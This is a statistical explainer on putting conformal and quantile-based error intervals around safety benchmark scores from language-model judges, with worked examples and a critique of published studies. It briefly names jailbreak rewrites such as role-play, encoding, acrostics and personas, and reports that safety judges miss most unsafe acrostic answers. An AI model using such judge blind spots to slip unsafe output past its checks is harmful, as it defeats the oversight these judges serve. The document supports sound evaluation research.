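# Prediction intervals for safety benchmark scores given by language-model judges

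## Model-graded safety scores and the errors an interval should cover

Conformal and quantile-based prediction intervals can put a reliable error range around the score a language model gives to an AI system's answer. The guarantee holds only for answers from the same source as the human-labeled answers used to set the range's width, and it applies to individual answers rather than to the benchmark score, which averages thousands of them.

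Safety benchmarks measure how often an AI system (the graded system) responds to a prompt in a way that breaks a stated policy, for instance by giving instructions for a crime. One run can produce tens of thousands of answers, and human raters are slow and expensive, so developers commonly use a second language model, the judge, to score them. The reference label is the verdict or rating that a human rater gives, or would give, to the same answer, and a judge is accurate if its scores closely match the reference labels. Every judge gets some answers wrong, and an interval around its score is meant to show how wrong the score may be.

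### From prompt to reported rate

C-SafeQA, a Chinese-language benchmark from September 2026, is a convenient example because it includes both a reference label and several judges' verdicts for the same answers. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts, a question and a statement, for each of 269 points in an internal safety policy. They then rewrote these 538 plain prompts in 21 ways that can get past a system's safeguards, such as role-play, encoding, translation and acrostics, which added 8,877 prompts. Four systems answered every prompt once, giving 37,660 answers, each labelled safe, unsafe or disputed. The reported figure for each system is the percentage of its answers labelled unsafe, excluding disputed ones, and it ranged from 11.06% for Qwen3.5-397B to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5.

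Many benchmarks use a single judge to label answers. C-SafeQA built its reference labels by having three strong language models vote and a fourth decide the cases where they split. Three human experts then checked between 20% and 80% of the answers, with larger shares where the models had disagreed, and the experts' labels overrode the models' on the answers they checked. Most of the reference labels are therefore still model verdicts, so error rates computed against them measure disagreement with an audited panel of models, a weaker standard than full human labeling.

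Developers use the same design in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI had language models grade each of GPT-5's safety test answers against the company's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of such tests as a "safe completion rate". Some judges rate on a scale instead. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, the judge rates each answer's danger from 0 to 3, and the reported danger rate is the share of answers rated 2 or higher.

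To learn how often a judge errs, someone has to label a sample by hand. Answers with both a judge score and a reference label can form a calibration set, which determines the width of a prediction interval. These samples tend to be small. For *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 6,920 answers on whether they matched an expected unsafe answer. Two people labeled 100 of them and agreed with the judge on 96 and 95, respectively. Agreement was high, but with 100 labels, an observed disagreement rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

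### Three quantities, two kinds of interval

A reader of judge scores may want to know the reference label of one particular answer. Suppose a judge rates an answer 2 on the scale from 0 to 3. A prediction interval gives a range for the human rating of that answer, perhaps 1 to 3, and conformal methods choose the width of the range from the judge's errors on the calibration set. Coverage is the probability that the range contains the reference label. With 90% coverage, the range may miss the label for one answer in ten, and those misses can be concentrated in one kind of answer. If 9% of the answers are harmful, the intervals can miss on every harmful answer and still have 90% coverage. Where the reference label is a plain yes or no, as it is in most of the benchmarks above, the range can only be "harmful", "harmless" or "either", and "either" gives no information about the label.

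More often the reader wants the benchmark's true rate (or true mean, on a rating scale), which is the result human raters would give if they labeled every answer. This is a fixed number, so it calls for a confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the number in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Confidence intervals shrink as more answers are labeled. Prediction intervals settle at a certain width, because a larger calibration set improves the estimate of how far the judge typically strays from human raters but doesn't reduce that distance.

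A developer may have human labels for last year's systems but only judge scores for a new one. The new system's true rate is also a fixed number, but the evidence about the judge's error comes from other systems, so the interval has to account for how much that error varies between systems. This again calls for a prediction interval, with the whole system as its unit. Each calibration example would be one system with a judge rate and a human rate. C-SafeQA contains 37,660 answers but only four such examples, far too few to estimate errors that occur one time in twenty. Once raters label a random sample of the new system's own answers, the developer can instead compute a confidence interval for that system's rate, which is much easier.

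### Sampling noise and judge error

If a judge flags 12% of 5,000 answers as harmful, the usual 95% interval is about 12% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. It can be calculated as a Wilson interval or with the bootstrap. The Wilson interval contains every underlying flag rate that a test at the 5% level would not reject given 600 flagged answers. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples 5,000 verdicts with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting flag rates. The two intervals are nearly identical at this sample size. Both describe how much the judge's flag rate would vary with a new sample of prompts and answers. Neither uses human labels, so the same verdicts would give the same interval however accurate the judge was.

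The true rate may be 9%, well outside that interval. Say that 450 of the 5,000 answers are harmful and the judge catches 360 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Of the 4,550 harmless answers it wrongly flags 240, so its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it labels correctly, is 94.7%. The flags add up to 600, or 12%. In general

expected flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

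The number of answers does not appear in this formula. With 500,000 answers the interval would tighten to plus or minus 0.09 points and still sit around 12%. (Human labels from the graded system can correct the figure, and a later section explains how.)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, under this formula, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the judge described above, the two rates are equal at about 21%. A very safe system therefore looks worse than it is, a very unsafe one looks better, and a real gap of 10 points between two systems appears as about 7.5. Lee and colleagues also note that existing frameworks for benchmark error bars treat the judge's labels as true.

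The judge in this example is fairly good. Yang and colleagues ran seven specialized safety judges on about 35,000 answers to their rewritten prompts, after excluding disputed cases. According to the reference labels, 20% of those answers were unsafe. The last column below applies the formula above to the measured error rates.

| Judge | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | All answers flagged (implied) |
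|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

On identical answers, a benchmark could report anything from 7% to 64% depending on its judge, and the usual 95% interval around each figure would extend half a point or less on either side. Even as a measure of sampling error, that interval is too narrow, because the answers come from rewritings of the same 538 prompts and are not independent. YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the reference rate, but it misses more than a third of the unsafe answers, and its false alarms roughly offset those misses. The rate also depends on how verdicts are counted. Qwen3Guard can return "disputed", which the table counts as safe. Counting it as unsafe would raise its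 overall rate from 15% to 24%.

Judges did no better in a smaller check against human labels. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, human raters found 15% of 194 answers dangerous, while judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters rated 41%, 55% and 32% dangerous. Sampling error on 194 answers is around 7 percentage points at most. A frontier model would probably do better than these small judges, but the gap suggests how much error an ordinary error bar can leave out.

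*AILuminate* (2025) describes the general safety benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It lists three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, the randomness of a system's responses, and judge error, which MLCommons calls the largest. MLCommons calculates each end of its error band from one of the judge's two error rates, and warns that the band can span several of the benchmark's grades. It also lists judge error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" among the limitations of its later jailbreak benchmark.

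Significance tests on raw judge scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between conditions that did not differ and ran standard significance tests on the raw judge scores. The tests produced false positives too often. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small consistent bias is more likely to reach significance when a judge's scores have little random noise. The problem matters for developers' safety reports, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which calls two models comparable on a category where there is "no statistically significant difference" between them. If such a test uses raw grader verdicts,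 it can detect a difference caused by the grader rather than the models, or miss a real difference that the grader's errors have shrunk.

### Errors that move with the system and the prompts

If a judge had the same error rates everywhere, one good calibration set would be enough for every later benchmark run. *AILuminate* relies on a weaker form of this assumption. Its judge flags too many harmless answers, but the benchmark grades each system relative to reference systems scored by the same judge. Much of the bias should therefore cancel, but only if the judge errs about equally on the graded system and the reference systems.

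A judge's error rates probably differ from one graded system to another. In C-SafeQA, the judges' errors varied widely with how the prompt had been rewritten. When the prompt asked for an acrostic, with lines whose first characters spell out a risky phrase, the seven judges caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe answers. On three role-play templates, PolyGuard flagged nearly every safe answer as unsafe. The graded systems were also vulnerable to different prompts. Kimi-K2.5 was especially vulnerable to a persona prompt and to reversed statements, whereas Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 mostly resisted personas but were vulnerable to acrostics and scrambled text. Even a judge that treated every system alike on each kind of prompt would therefore have a different overall miss rate for each system, because the mix of unsafe answers differs. Judge errors can also distort rankings. In *Detecting Is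 Not Resolving*, the two smaller judges' rankings of the graded systems correlated with the human ranking at only 0.26.

The other worry is distribution shift, which occurs when the calibration and test examples come from different distributions. Calibration sets are often older, milder or more ordinary than the answers that matter. Yang and colleagues compared plain with rewritten prompts across seven judges and seven risk categories, and disagreement with the reference labels was higher for the rewritten prompts in 45 of the 49 combinations. An interval calibrated on the plain prompts would be too narrow for the rewritten ones. Attacks can make this worse by searching for answers that the judge flags by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms. Judges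 also change, and a calibration set scored by an earlier grader measures that grader's errors rather than the current one's. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those for GPT-6 Astra, since policies, graders and datasets evolve.

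## How conformal prediction and conformalized quantile regression build an interval

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any predictive model, using only the size of the model's errors on a calibration set. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed it in the late 1990s. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, now the most widely used, in 2002.

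### Split conformal prediction

The developer starts with n calibration answers and picks an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

1. Fit a predictor f that gives a predicted reference label f(x) for an answer x, using data outside the calibration set. If f(x) is simply the judge's score, there is nothing to fit.
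2. For each calibration answer, compute a nonconformity score, usually the absolute error s = |y − f(x)|, where y is the reference label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new answer, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Position k is slightly higher than the ordinary 90th percentile of the calibration scores, which matters in small samples. With 20 calibration answers, the ordinary percentile is the 18th smallest score, while the formula gives the 19th. By the argument below, using the 18th score gives coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%, and using the 19th gives 19/21, or 90.5%.

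Absolute error is only one possible score. For any score s(x, y), the method returns every label y whose score is at most q. The choice of score affects how wide the intervals are and how their width varies between answers, but the guarantee holds whichever score is used.

### Why the interval covers the label

We call the new answer number n + 1. We haven't seen its reference label, so we can't compute its nonconformity score. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

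1. By construction, the interval contains the new answer's label exactly when its score is at most q.
2. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
3. If the n + 1 answers are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. This is the only line that uses exchangeability.
4. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because step 3 of the procedure rounds up.

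The same calculation gives an upper limit on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can raise coverage above that limit but cannot lower it below 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee does not require an accurate judge. Suppose a judge rates every answer 2 points too high. Every calibration error is 2, so q is 2 and the interval always includes the human rating. The interval is wider than necessary, because subtracting 2 from the judge's score first would remove the need for any margin. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage, though the resulting sets are useless in practice.

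The rank argument also works when the judge's errors depend on the type of answer, as long as the calibration answers and the new answer come from the same mixture of types. For example, a judge might be nearly perfect on answers to plain prompts but miss most unsafe acrostics. The 90% coverage is then an average over the mixture, known as marginal coverage.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If raters label a random 200 of the 5,000 answers in a benchmark run, those 200 and a randomly chosen unlabeled answer are exchangeable, even if many of the answers respond to rewordings of the same prompt. The assumption fails if the 200 labeled answers come from last year's system or from easier prompts. Weighted versions of the method, which a later section covers, are meant to correct for some of these failures.

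The predictor also has to be fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the exact condition, which is that the calibration and test examples must be exchangeable given the data used for fitting. Developers can easily break this condition when they build a judge. If they try several judge prompts, keep the one that agrees best with the calibration labels, and then compute q from those same labels, the calibration errors will tend to be too small and the guarantee no longer holds. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on a different set of labeled answers.

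### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

With absolute errors, every interval has the same width, 2q, before any trimming to the ends of the scale. This suits a judge poorly if it is reliable on some answers and erratic on others. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for such uneven errors. They predicted human ratings of text and dialogue summaries from the log-probabilities that a judge gave to each possible rating. The size of the prediction errors varied with those log-probabilities for every judge and every quality rated (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Results were mixed on four smaller sets of reasoning problems, with around 200 examples each.

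Quantile regression predicts a level that the label for answers like x stays at or below with a chosen probability τ, whereas ordinary regression predicts the average label. For a 90% interval, the developer fits one model for τ = 0.05 and another for τ = 0.95, and the interval runs from the first prediction to the second. The interval is wider for answers where people's ratings are less predictable.

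To train such a model, the developer replaces the usual squared error with the pinball loss. For a label y and a prediction p, the loss is

τ × (y − p) if y is above p, and (1 − τ) × (p − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each point by which it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 per point for every label above it and raises the loss by 0.05 per point for every label below it. These changes balance when 95% of the labels are below the prediction, which is then the 95% quantile. At τ = 0.5, the two weights are equal and the best prediction is the median.

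If the two models were exactly right, their interval would have 90% coverage for every kind of answer. But they are estimated from a limited sample, and with a flexible model, 5% of the training labels can lie above the upper line while far more than 5% of new labels do. Some quantile estimators provably converge to the true quantiles as the sample grows, under conditions on the model and the data, but these proofs don't guarantee that the estimates are accurate with a sample of 200.

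Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) measured this problem in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, the paper that introduced the method. On eleven standard regression datasets, with a target of 90%, quantile neural networks averaged 88.5% coverage and quantile random forests averaged 92.6%. The paper also cites earlier work in which the coverage of quantile neural networks ranged from the target of 95% to well below 50%, depending on how the researchers tuned them.

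### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) keeps the two quantile models and corrects them with a calibration set. The developer fits the models on one part of the labeled data, which gives a lower prediction lo(x) and an upper prediction hi(x). For each answer in the other part, the nonconformity score is

E = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)).

E is the distance from the label to the nearer end of the predicted range, counted as negative if the label is inside the range. The developer sorts the values of E, takes the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before, and calls it Q. The interval for a new answer runs from lo(x) − Q to hi(x) + Q.

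Q is positive and widens every interval if the quantile models' intervals were too narrow, or negative and narrows every interval if they were too wide. The earlier proof applies unchanged, since a label is inside the adjusted interval exactly when its score is at most Q. As before, the proof guarantees marginal coverage. Q moves the ends by the same amount for every answer, so it can't correct models whose intervals are too narrow for one kind of answer and too wide for another.

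In the same experiments, Romano and colleagues rescaled each dataset's labels to a common size. CQR with neural networks covered 90.05% of the labels, with intervals that averaged 1.40 in length. The average length was 2.16 for standard split conformal prediction with a neural network, at almost the same coverage, and 1.81 for an older method that divides each error by an estimate of its typical size. The older method has to learn the typical size of errors from the data used to fit the predictor, and a network that has nearly memorized those data makes almost no errors on them.

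CQR needs some of the human labels to fit its quantile models, while a developer who uses the judge's raw score as the predictor can use every label for calibration. This difference matters when labels are scarce. Romano and colleagues divided their training data equally, which with 200 labels would leave 100 for calibration. Giving up the other 100 may be worthwhile if the judge's reliability varies a lot between answers, but probably isn't if its errors are similar everywhere. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that CQR typically gives tighter intervals than a similar method from the same year, and they discuss how to choose the split.

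### A worked example with 19 answers

Suppose a judge and a human rater have each scored 19 answers on a harm scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and the developer wants 90% coverage. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the 18th smallest nonconformity score sets the width. The numbers in the table are invented. The predicted ranges come from quantile models the developer fitted on other answers, with the judge's score as the only input.

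| Judge's score | Human ratings | Absolute errors | Predicted range | CQR scores | Interval from absolute errors | Interval from CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (eight answers) | 0 (eight answers) | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0 (eight answers) | 1 to 3 | 1 only |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.2 to 2.7 | 0.2, −0.7, 0.3 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 0, 1 | 1.3 to 4.2 | 0.3, −1.2, −0.2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
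| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 2, 0 | 2.2 to 4.8 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 0 | 4.1 to 5.0 | 0.1, 0 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

The absolute errors are twelve 0s, four 1s, two 2s and one 3. The 18th smallest is 2, so the interval is the judge's score plus or minus 2, cut off at the ends of the scale. For an answer that the judge rates 3, the interval covers the entire scale and so rules out no scores.

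The largest CQR scores are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the 18th smallest is 0.3, and each predicted range grows by 0.3 at both ends. For an answer that the judge rates 1, the range becomes 0.7 to 1.8, which contains only the rating 1. For an answer that the judge rates 3, it becomes 1.0 to 4.5, which contains the ratings 1 to 4. On these 19 answers, the intervals contain an average of 2.4 possible ratings, compared with 3.6 for the intervals built from absolute errors. Both methods miss the same answer, which the judge rated 4 and the human rated 1.

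That miss is a false alarm, but a safety evaluator may care more about answers that are worse than the judge's score suggests. Romano and colleagues give a version of CQR that calibrates the two ends separately, each with its own error rate. This usually widens the interval, and in their experiments it lengthened the neural-network intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. An evaluator can also drop the lower end and assign the whole 10% error rate to the upper one. In the example, the 18th smallest value of the human rating minus the judge's score is 1, so the human rating of a new answer is at most one point above the judge's with at least 90% probability.

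### When the predictor is a language-model judge

The simplest input from a judge is the score it writes. Many models also provide log-probabilities for the tokens they could have written, which show how close the judge came to giving a different rating. Sheng and colleagues prompt a judge to reason and then rate a text from 1 to 5. They take the log-probability of each possible rating at the position where the judge writes its rating, and merge tokens with the same meaning, such as "2" and "two". These five numbers are the only input to their quantile models, which for CQR are gradient-boosted regressions (sums of many small decision trees). Two answers with the same five numbers therefore get the same interval, even if their texts differ.

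The proof requires each pair of judge output and human rating to be exchangeable with the others. Sheng and colleagues assume that the judge's outputs are exchangeable because, intuitively, evaluating one text shouldn't interfere with evaluating another. This is a reason to expect independence between answers. But exchangeability also requires that the calibration and test answers come from the same distribution and that people rate them by the same standard, and separate calls to a judge ensure neither.

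Human ratings are discrete, which makes ties common. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties can raise coverage above the usual upper limit by as much as the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. On a five-point scale this probability is close to one, so the raised limit is of little use. The effect is strongest for yes-or-no labels. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, a judge that errs on 8% of answers gives q = 0, so each interval contains only the judge's verdict. A judge that errs on 12% gives q = 1, so every interval contains both labels and coverage is 100%. A randomized version removes the excess coverage, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually skip it.

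Conformal prediction works better on yes-or-no labels if the judge supplies a probability. The nonconformity score can then be one minus the probability the judge gave the correct verdict, and the method reports every verdict with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3, so an answer the judge considers 95% likely to be harmful gets "harmful" alone, and one at 60% gets "either". How often the method reports a single verdict depends on how well the judge's confidence tracks its errors.

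The rating scale runs from 1 to 5, so a developer can cut off any part of an interval outside that range without losing coverage. Ratings are whole numbers, so the developer can also round the ends of the interval. Sheng and colleagues give the example of an interval from 2.2 to 3.9. Rounding both ends inward leaves only the rating 3, and coverage stays the same because the parts removed contained no possible rating. Rounding outward gives 2 to 4, which can't lower coverage and raises it if people ever rate such answers 2 or 4. Inward rounding can also leave nothing, as with an interval from 3.2 to 3.8, which contains no whole number.

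The interval's endpoints must be rounded to values the labels can take. If the reference label is the average of three raters' scores, it can be 3.33 or 4.67, and rounding the endpoints inward to whole numbers could exclude it. Sheng and colleagues handle such averages by treating the 1-to-5 scale as 13 values spaced one third apart. Their conformal intervals also contain only consecutive ratings, whereas a method that treats the five ratings as unrelated categories can return a set such as "1 or 5", which is hard to interpret.

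The same construction works with several judges. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) first builds a conformal interval from each judge, then averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed more with the others. The averaged interval has no guarantee of its own, so Liu calibrates it with the CQR score on a further set of labeled answers. Only this set supports the final guarantee, and it can be small. In Liu's experiments it is 10% of each dataset, or about 20 answers in the smaller ones. Liu's description of the method uses the ordinary 1 − α quantile, but the proof uses position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 20 answers, this is the difference between the 85.7% and 90.5% coverage described above.

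### How coverage varies, and the smallest usable calibration set

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Once the developer has drawn one, q is fixed, and the intervals cover a fixed but unknown share of future answers, which may be above or below 90%.

If the answers are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, the distribution of the coverage is known exactly. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The table gives the results for a 90% target.

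| Calibration answers | Position of q | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18th | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

With 200 answers, coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, far more than the 100 or 200 human labels many safety benchmarks have. A developer with few labels can instead use a larger score as the cutoff. With 200 answers, using the 188th smallest score rather than the 181st widens the intervals but gives at least 95% confidence that coverage is 90% or more.

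These figures hold only if the answers are independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If the 200 answers come from rewritings of 20 prompts, the errors for rewritings of the same prompt are probably similar, and coverage on new prompts could vary much more than the table shows.

The method needs a minimum number of calibration answers to give a useful interval. Since q is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores, k cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 9 answers for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, q is infinite and the interval covers the whole rating scale. With exactly the minimum, the largest error in the calibration set determines the width, so a single careless human rating can make every interval too wide to be useful.

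The same minimums apply to any group of answers calibrated separately. If 9% of a benchmark's answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 human-labeled answers will contain about nine harmful ones, barely enough to calibrate a 90% interval on them alone.

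## Tests of conformal intervals on judge ratings

Since September 2025, four studies have built conformal intervals around judges' ratings and counted how often the human rating fell inside. On datasets with more than a thousand rated answers, coverage was usually close to the 90% target, but the intervals were often too wide to rule out many ratings. Every study also drew its calibration and test answers at random from the same dataset, which a developer grading a new system can't do. The judges rated summaries, answers to reasoning problems, image captions and answers to questions about images, and none of the studies used safety data.

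### Nine methods on summaries and reasoning problems

In a paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Sheng and colleagues compared nine conformal methods with three judges: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Two of their datasets were SummEval (1,600 summaries of news articles) and DialSumm (1,400 summaries of dialogues). Three people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance, and the average of the three ratings is the reference label. The third, ROSCOE, has four sets of about 200 answers to reasoning problems, each answer with a whole-number rating for overall quality. For every combination of dataset, judge and method, Sheng and colleagues drew 30 random splits, with half the data for calibration and half for testing.

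Four of the methods are variations on ideas from the previous section: CQR, a version of CQR that calibrates the two ends of each interval separately, and two "boosted" methods that adjust the nonconformity score to make intervals shorter. LVD gives more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new one. CHR and R2CCP divide the rating scale into small slices, estimate the probability that the human rating falls in each, and keep the most probable slices. Ordinal APS and Ordinal Risk Control start from the judge's most probable rating and add neighboring ratings until the total probability passes a threshold.

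The table shows results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the widest possible interval is 4 points. CosmosQA is one of the ROSCOE sets.

| Method | SummEval coherence: width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding | CosmosQA: width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 2.87 | 93% | 95% | 3.53 | 95% | 95% |
| CQR, separate ends | 2.91 | 94% | 95% | 3.90 | 99% | 99% |
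| Boosted CQR | 2.73 | 88% | 93% | 3.15 | 80% | 93% |
| Boosted LCP | 2.67 | 87% | 94% | 3.60 | 84% | 95% |
| LVD | 2.73 | 90% | 94% | 3.10 | 84% | 92% |
| CHR | 2.41 | 83% | 88% | 2.54 | 73% | 82% |
| R2CCP | 2.62 | 90% | 93% | 2.96 | 86% | 89% |
| Ordinal APS | 1.88 (rounded) | – | 65% | 0.73 (rounded) | – | 48% |
| Ordinal Risk Control | 2.02 (rounded) | – | 67% | 0.82 (rounded) | – | 49% |

CQR reached the target everywhere, but on the four ROSCOE sets its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide with this judge. R2CCP's intervals were narrower there, at 1.8 to 3.0 points, but covered only 84% to 86% of the human ratings. On SummEval, R2CCP covered 89% to 91%, with intervals 0.7 points wide for consistency, 0.9 for fluency, 2.0 for relevance and 2.6 for coherence.

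A larger judge didn't narrow the intervals. Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini five wordings of the same prompt, and the average width of R2CCP's intervals for coherence was between 2.97 and 3.09 for both models and all five wordings. A current frontier model might produce narrower intervals, since all of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025.

Some of the width comes from disagreement among the human raters. Sheng and colleagues also built intervals around one randomly chosen person's rating, using the average of all three people's ratings as the label. For coherence, these intervals were 2.0 points wide and covered 96% of the labels, compared with 2.7 points and 90% for GPT-4o mini with R2CCP on the same split. The comparison favors the human because that person's rating is part of the average, but even with this advantage, the rating has a margin of a full point either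 way.

### Rounding the ends and using the midpoints

Sheng and colleagues also rounded each end of an interval to the nearest possible rating. Coverage rose in nearly every test, while the average width hardly changed. The largest gains were on ROSCOE. On its e-SNLI set, with Qwen2.5 as the judge, LVD's coverage rose from 86% to 96%. Many human ratings had been just outside the original intervals.

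Rounding is easy and worth doing, but no theorem guarantees how much coverage it will add. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, R2CCP's coverage was still 87% on the ROSCOE math problems after rounding, and CHR's was below 84% on all four ROSCOE sets.

The midpoint of an interval can also replace the judge's score. On SummEval fluency, GPT-4o mini's raw scores differed from the mean human rating by 1.98 points on average, while the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals differed by 0.49. Midpoints were closer to the human mean than raw scores were for all four qualities and all three judges on both sets of summaries. The correlation with human rankings changed much less, which suggests that the midpoints mainly remove a consistent bias.

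On ROSCOE, the midpoints had a larger average error than the raw scores in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, judge and prompt. For math problems judged by Qwen2.5 with one of the two prompts, the average error was 1.06 points for the midpoints and 0.65 for the raw scores. The fitted model probably added more error than it removed because there were so few labeled answers. Conformal prediction may also have contributed little to the improvement on summaries. The midpoints use human labels, but the two alternatives they were compared with, the judge's raw score and its probability-weighted average, do not. An ordinary regression of human ratings on the judge's output might correct the bias just as well.

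Sheng and colleagues also showed the judge its own interval and asked it to reconsider its score. The judge mostly kept the original score, and its accuracy barely changed.

### Shortfalls that shift cannot explain

Distribution shift can't explain the low coverage in these tests. Randomly splitting the answers into calibration and test halves makes the answers exchangeable, so a correct conformal method covers at least 90% of the test labels on any dataset, averaged over all possible splits. An average well below 90% therefore suggests a problem with the software or the definition of the nonconformity score, or bad luck in the 30 splits.

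Chance is unlikely to explain R2CCP's low coverage on ROSCOE. With GPT-4o mini, coverage had a standard deviation of 8 to 10 points between splits, so the average of 30 splits is uncertain by less than 2 points, but it fell 4 to 6 points short of the target. Coverage also varied more between splits than a valid method's would. With 100 calibration and 100 test answers, a valid method's measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, or 5 if half of the calibration answers were used to fit the model.

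Sheng and colleagues suggest that ROSCOE has too few answers for good calibration. But a small calibration set makes coverage more variable without lowering its average. Even if the software used the ordinary 90th percentile of the scores, average coverage would fall by only about 1 percentage point with 100 calibration answers and 2 points with 50.

A more likely cause, though this is an inference, is that some methods fitted their models to the same answers they used to set the interval's width. The errors on those answers would then be too small, making the intervals too narrow. Sheng and colleagues describe only two halves of the data, with no separate set for fitting. They also found that R2CCP's average coverage rose toward 90% as they used more of the calibration half. Reusing answers would produce this rise, because a model overfits less with more data. CHR's results are also consistent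 with reuse. Its neural network made 1,000 passes over at most 100 answers, and its coverage on ROSCOE was 69% to 79% with GPT-4o mini.

The two ordinal methods failed much more severely. With GPT-4o mini on SummEval fluency, Ordinal APS covered 13.65% of the human ratings and Ordinal Risk Control 14.58%. A working calibration step would have widened the intervals in response to so many misses, to the whole scale if necessary. With DeepSeek as the judge, Ordinal APS covered 91% of the human ratings on the same summaries, using intervals 3.8 points wide.

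Three details in the paper's appendix may help explain the failure, though none of them settles it:

- Sheng and colleagues define the nonconformity score for Ordinal APS as 1 if the label is inside the interval and 0 if it is outside. This is backwards, since a worse fit should have a higher score. It is also circular, because the interval depends on the threshold that the scores are supposed to set. The formula could be a misprint, as they ran the method's original code with its default settings.
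- The method knows only the ratings 1 to 5, but the human averages on SummEval include values such as 4.67. Software that cut 4.67 down to 4 during calibration would set the threshold too low. This can't be the whole cause, because ROSCOE's labels are whole numbers and coverage there was still only 48% to 74% with GPT-4o mini and the same prompt as in the table.
- GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were about 2 points off. If the judge gives almost all its probability to ratings near its own score, the running total may round to 1 before it reaches the human rating, and the threshold then can't tell a small miss from a large one.

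A later study of image judges ran its own version of Ordinal APS and had the opposite problem. Its intervals covered 99.9% of the labels because they almost always included the entire scale. The two studies also used different data, but the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on the implementation.

### What a random split leaves untested

SummEval consists of 100 articles, each summarized by the same 16 systems. After a random split, a typical test summary has about 50 calibration summaries from the same system and seven or eight of the same article. None of the four studies held out a whole system, so none tested the intervals on a system missing from the calibration set. A developer who wants to grade a new model with last year's human labels would need intervals for such a system.

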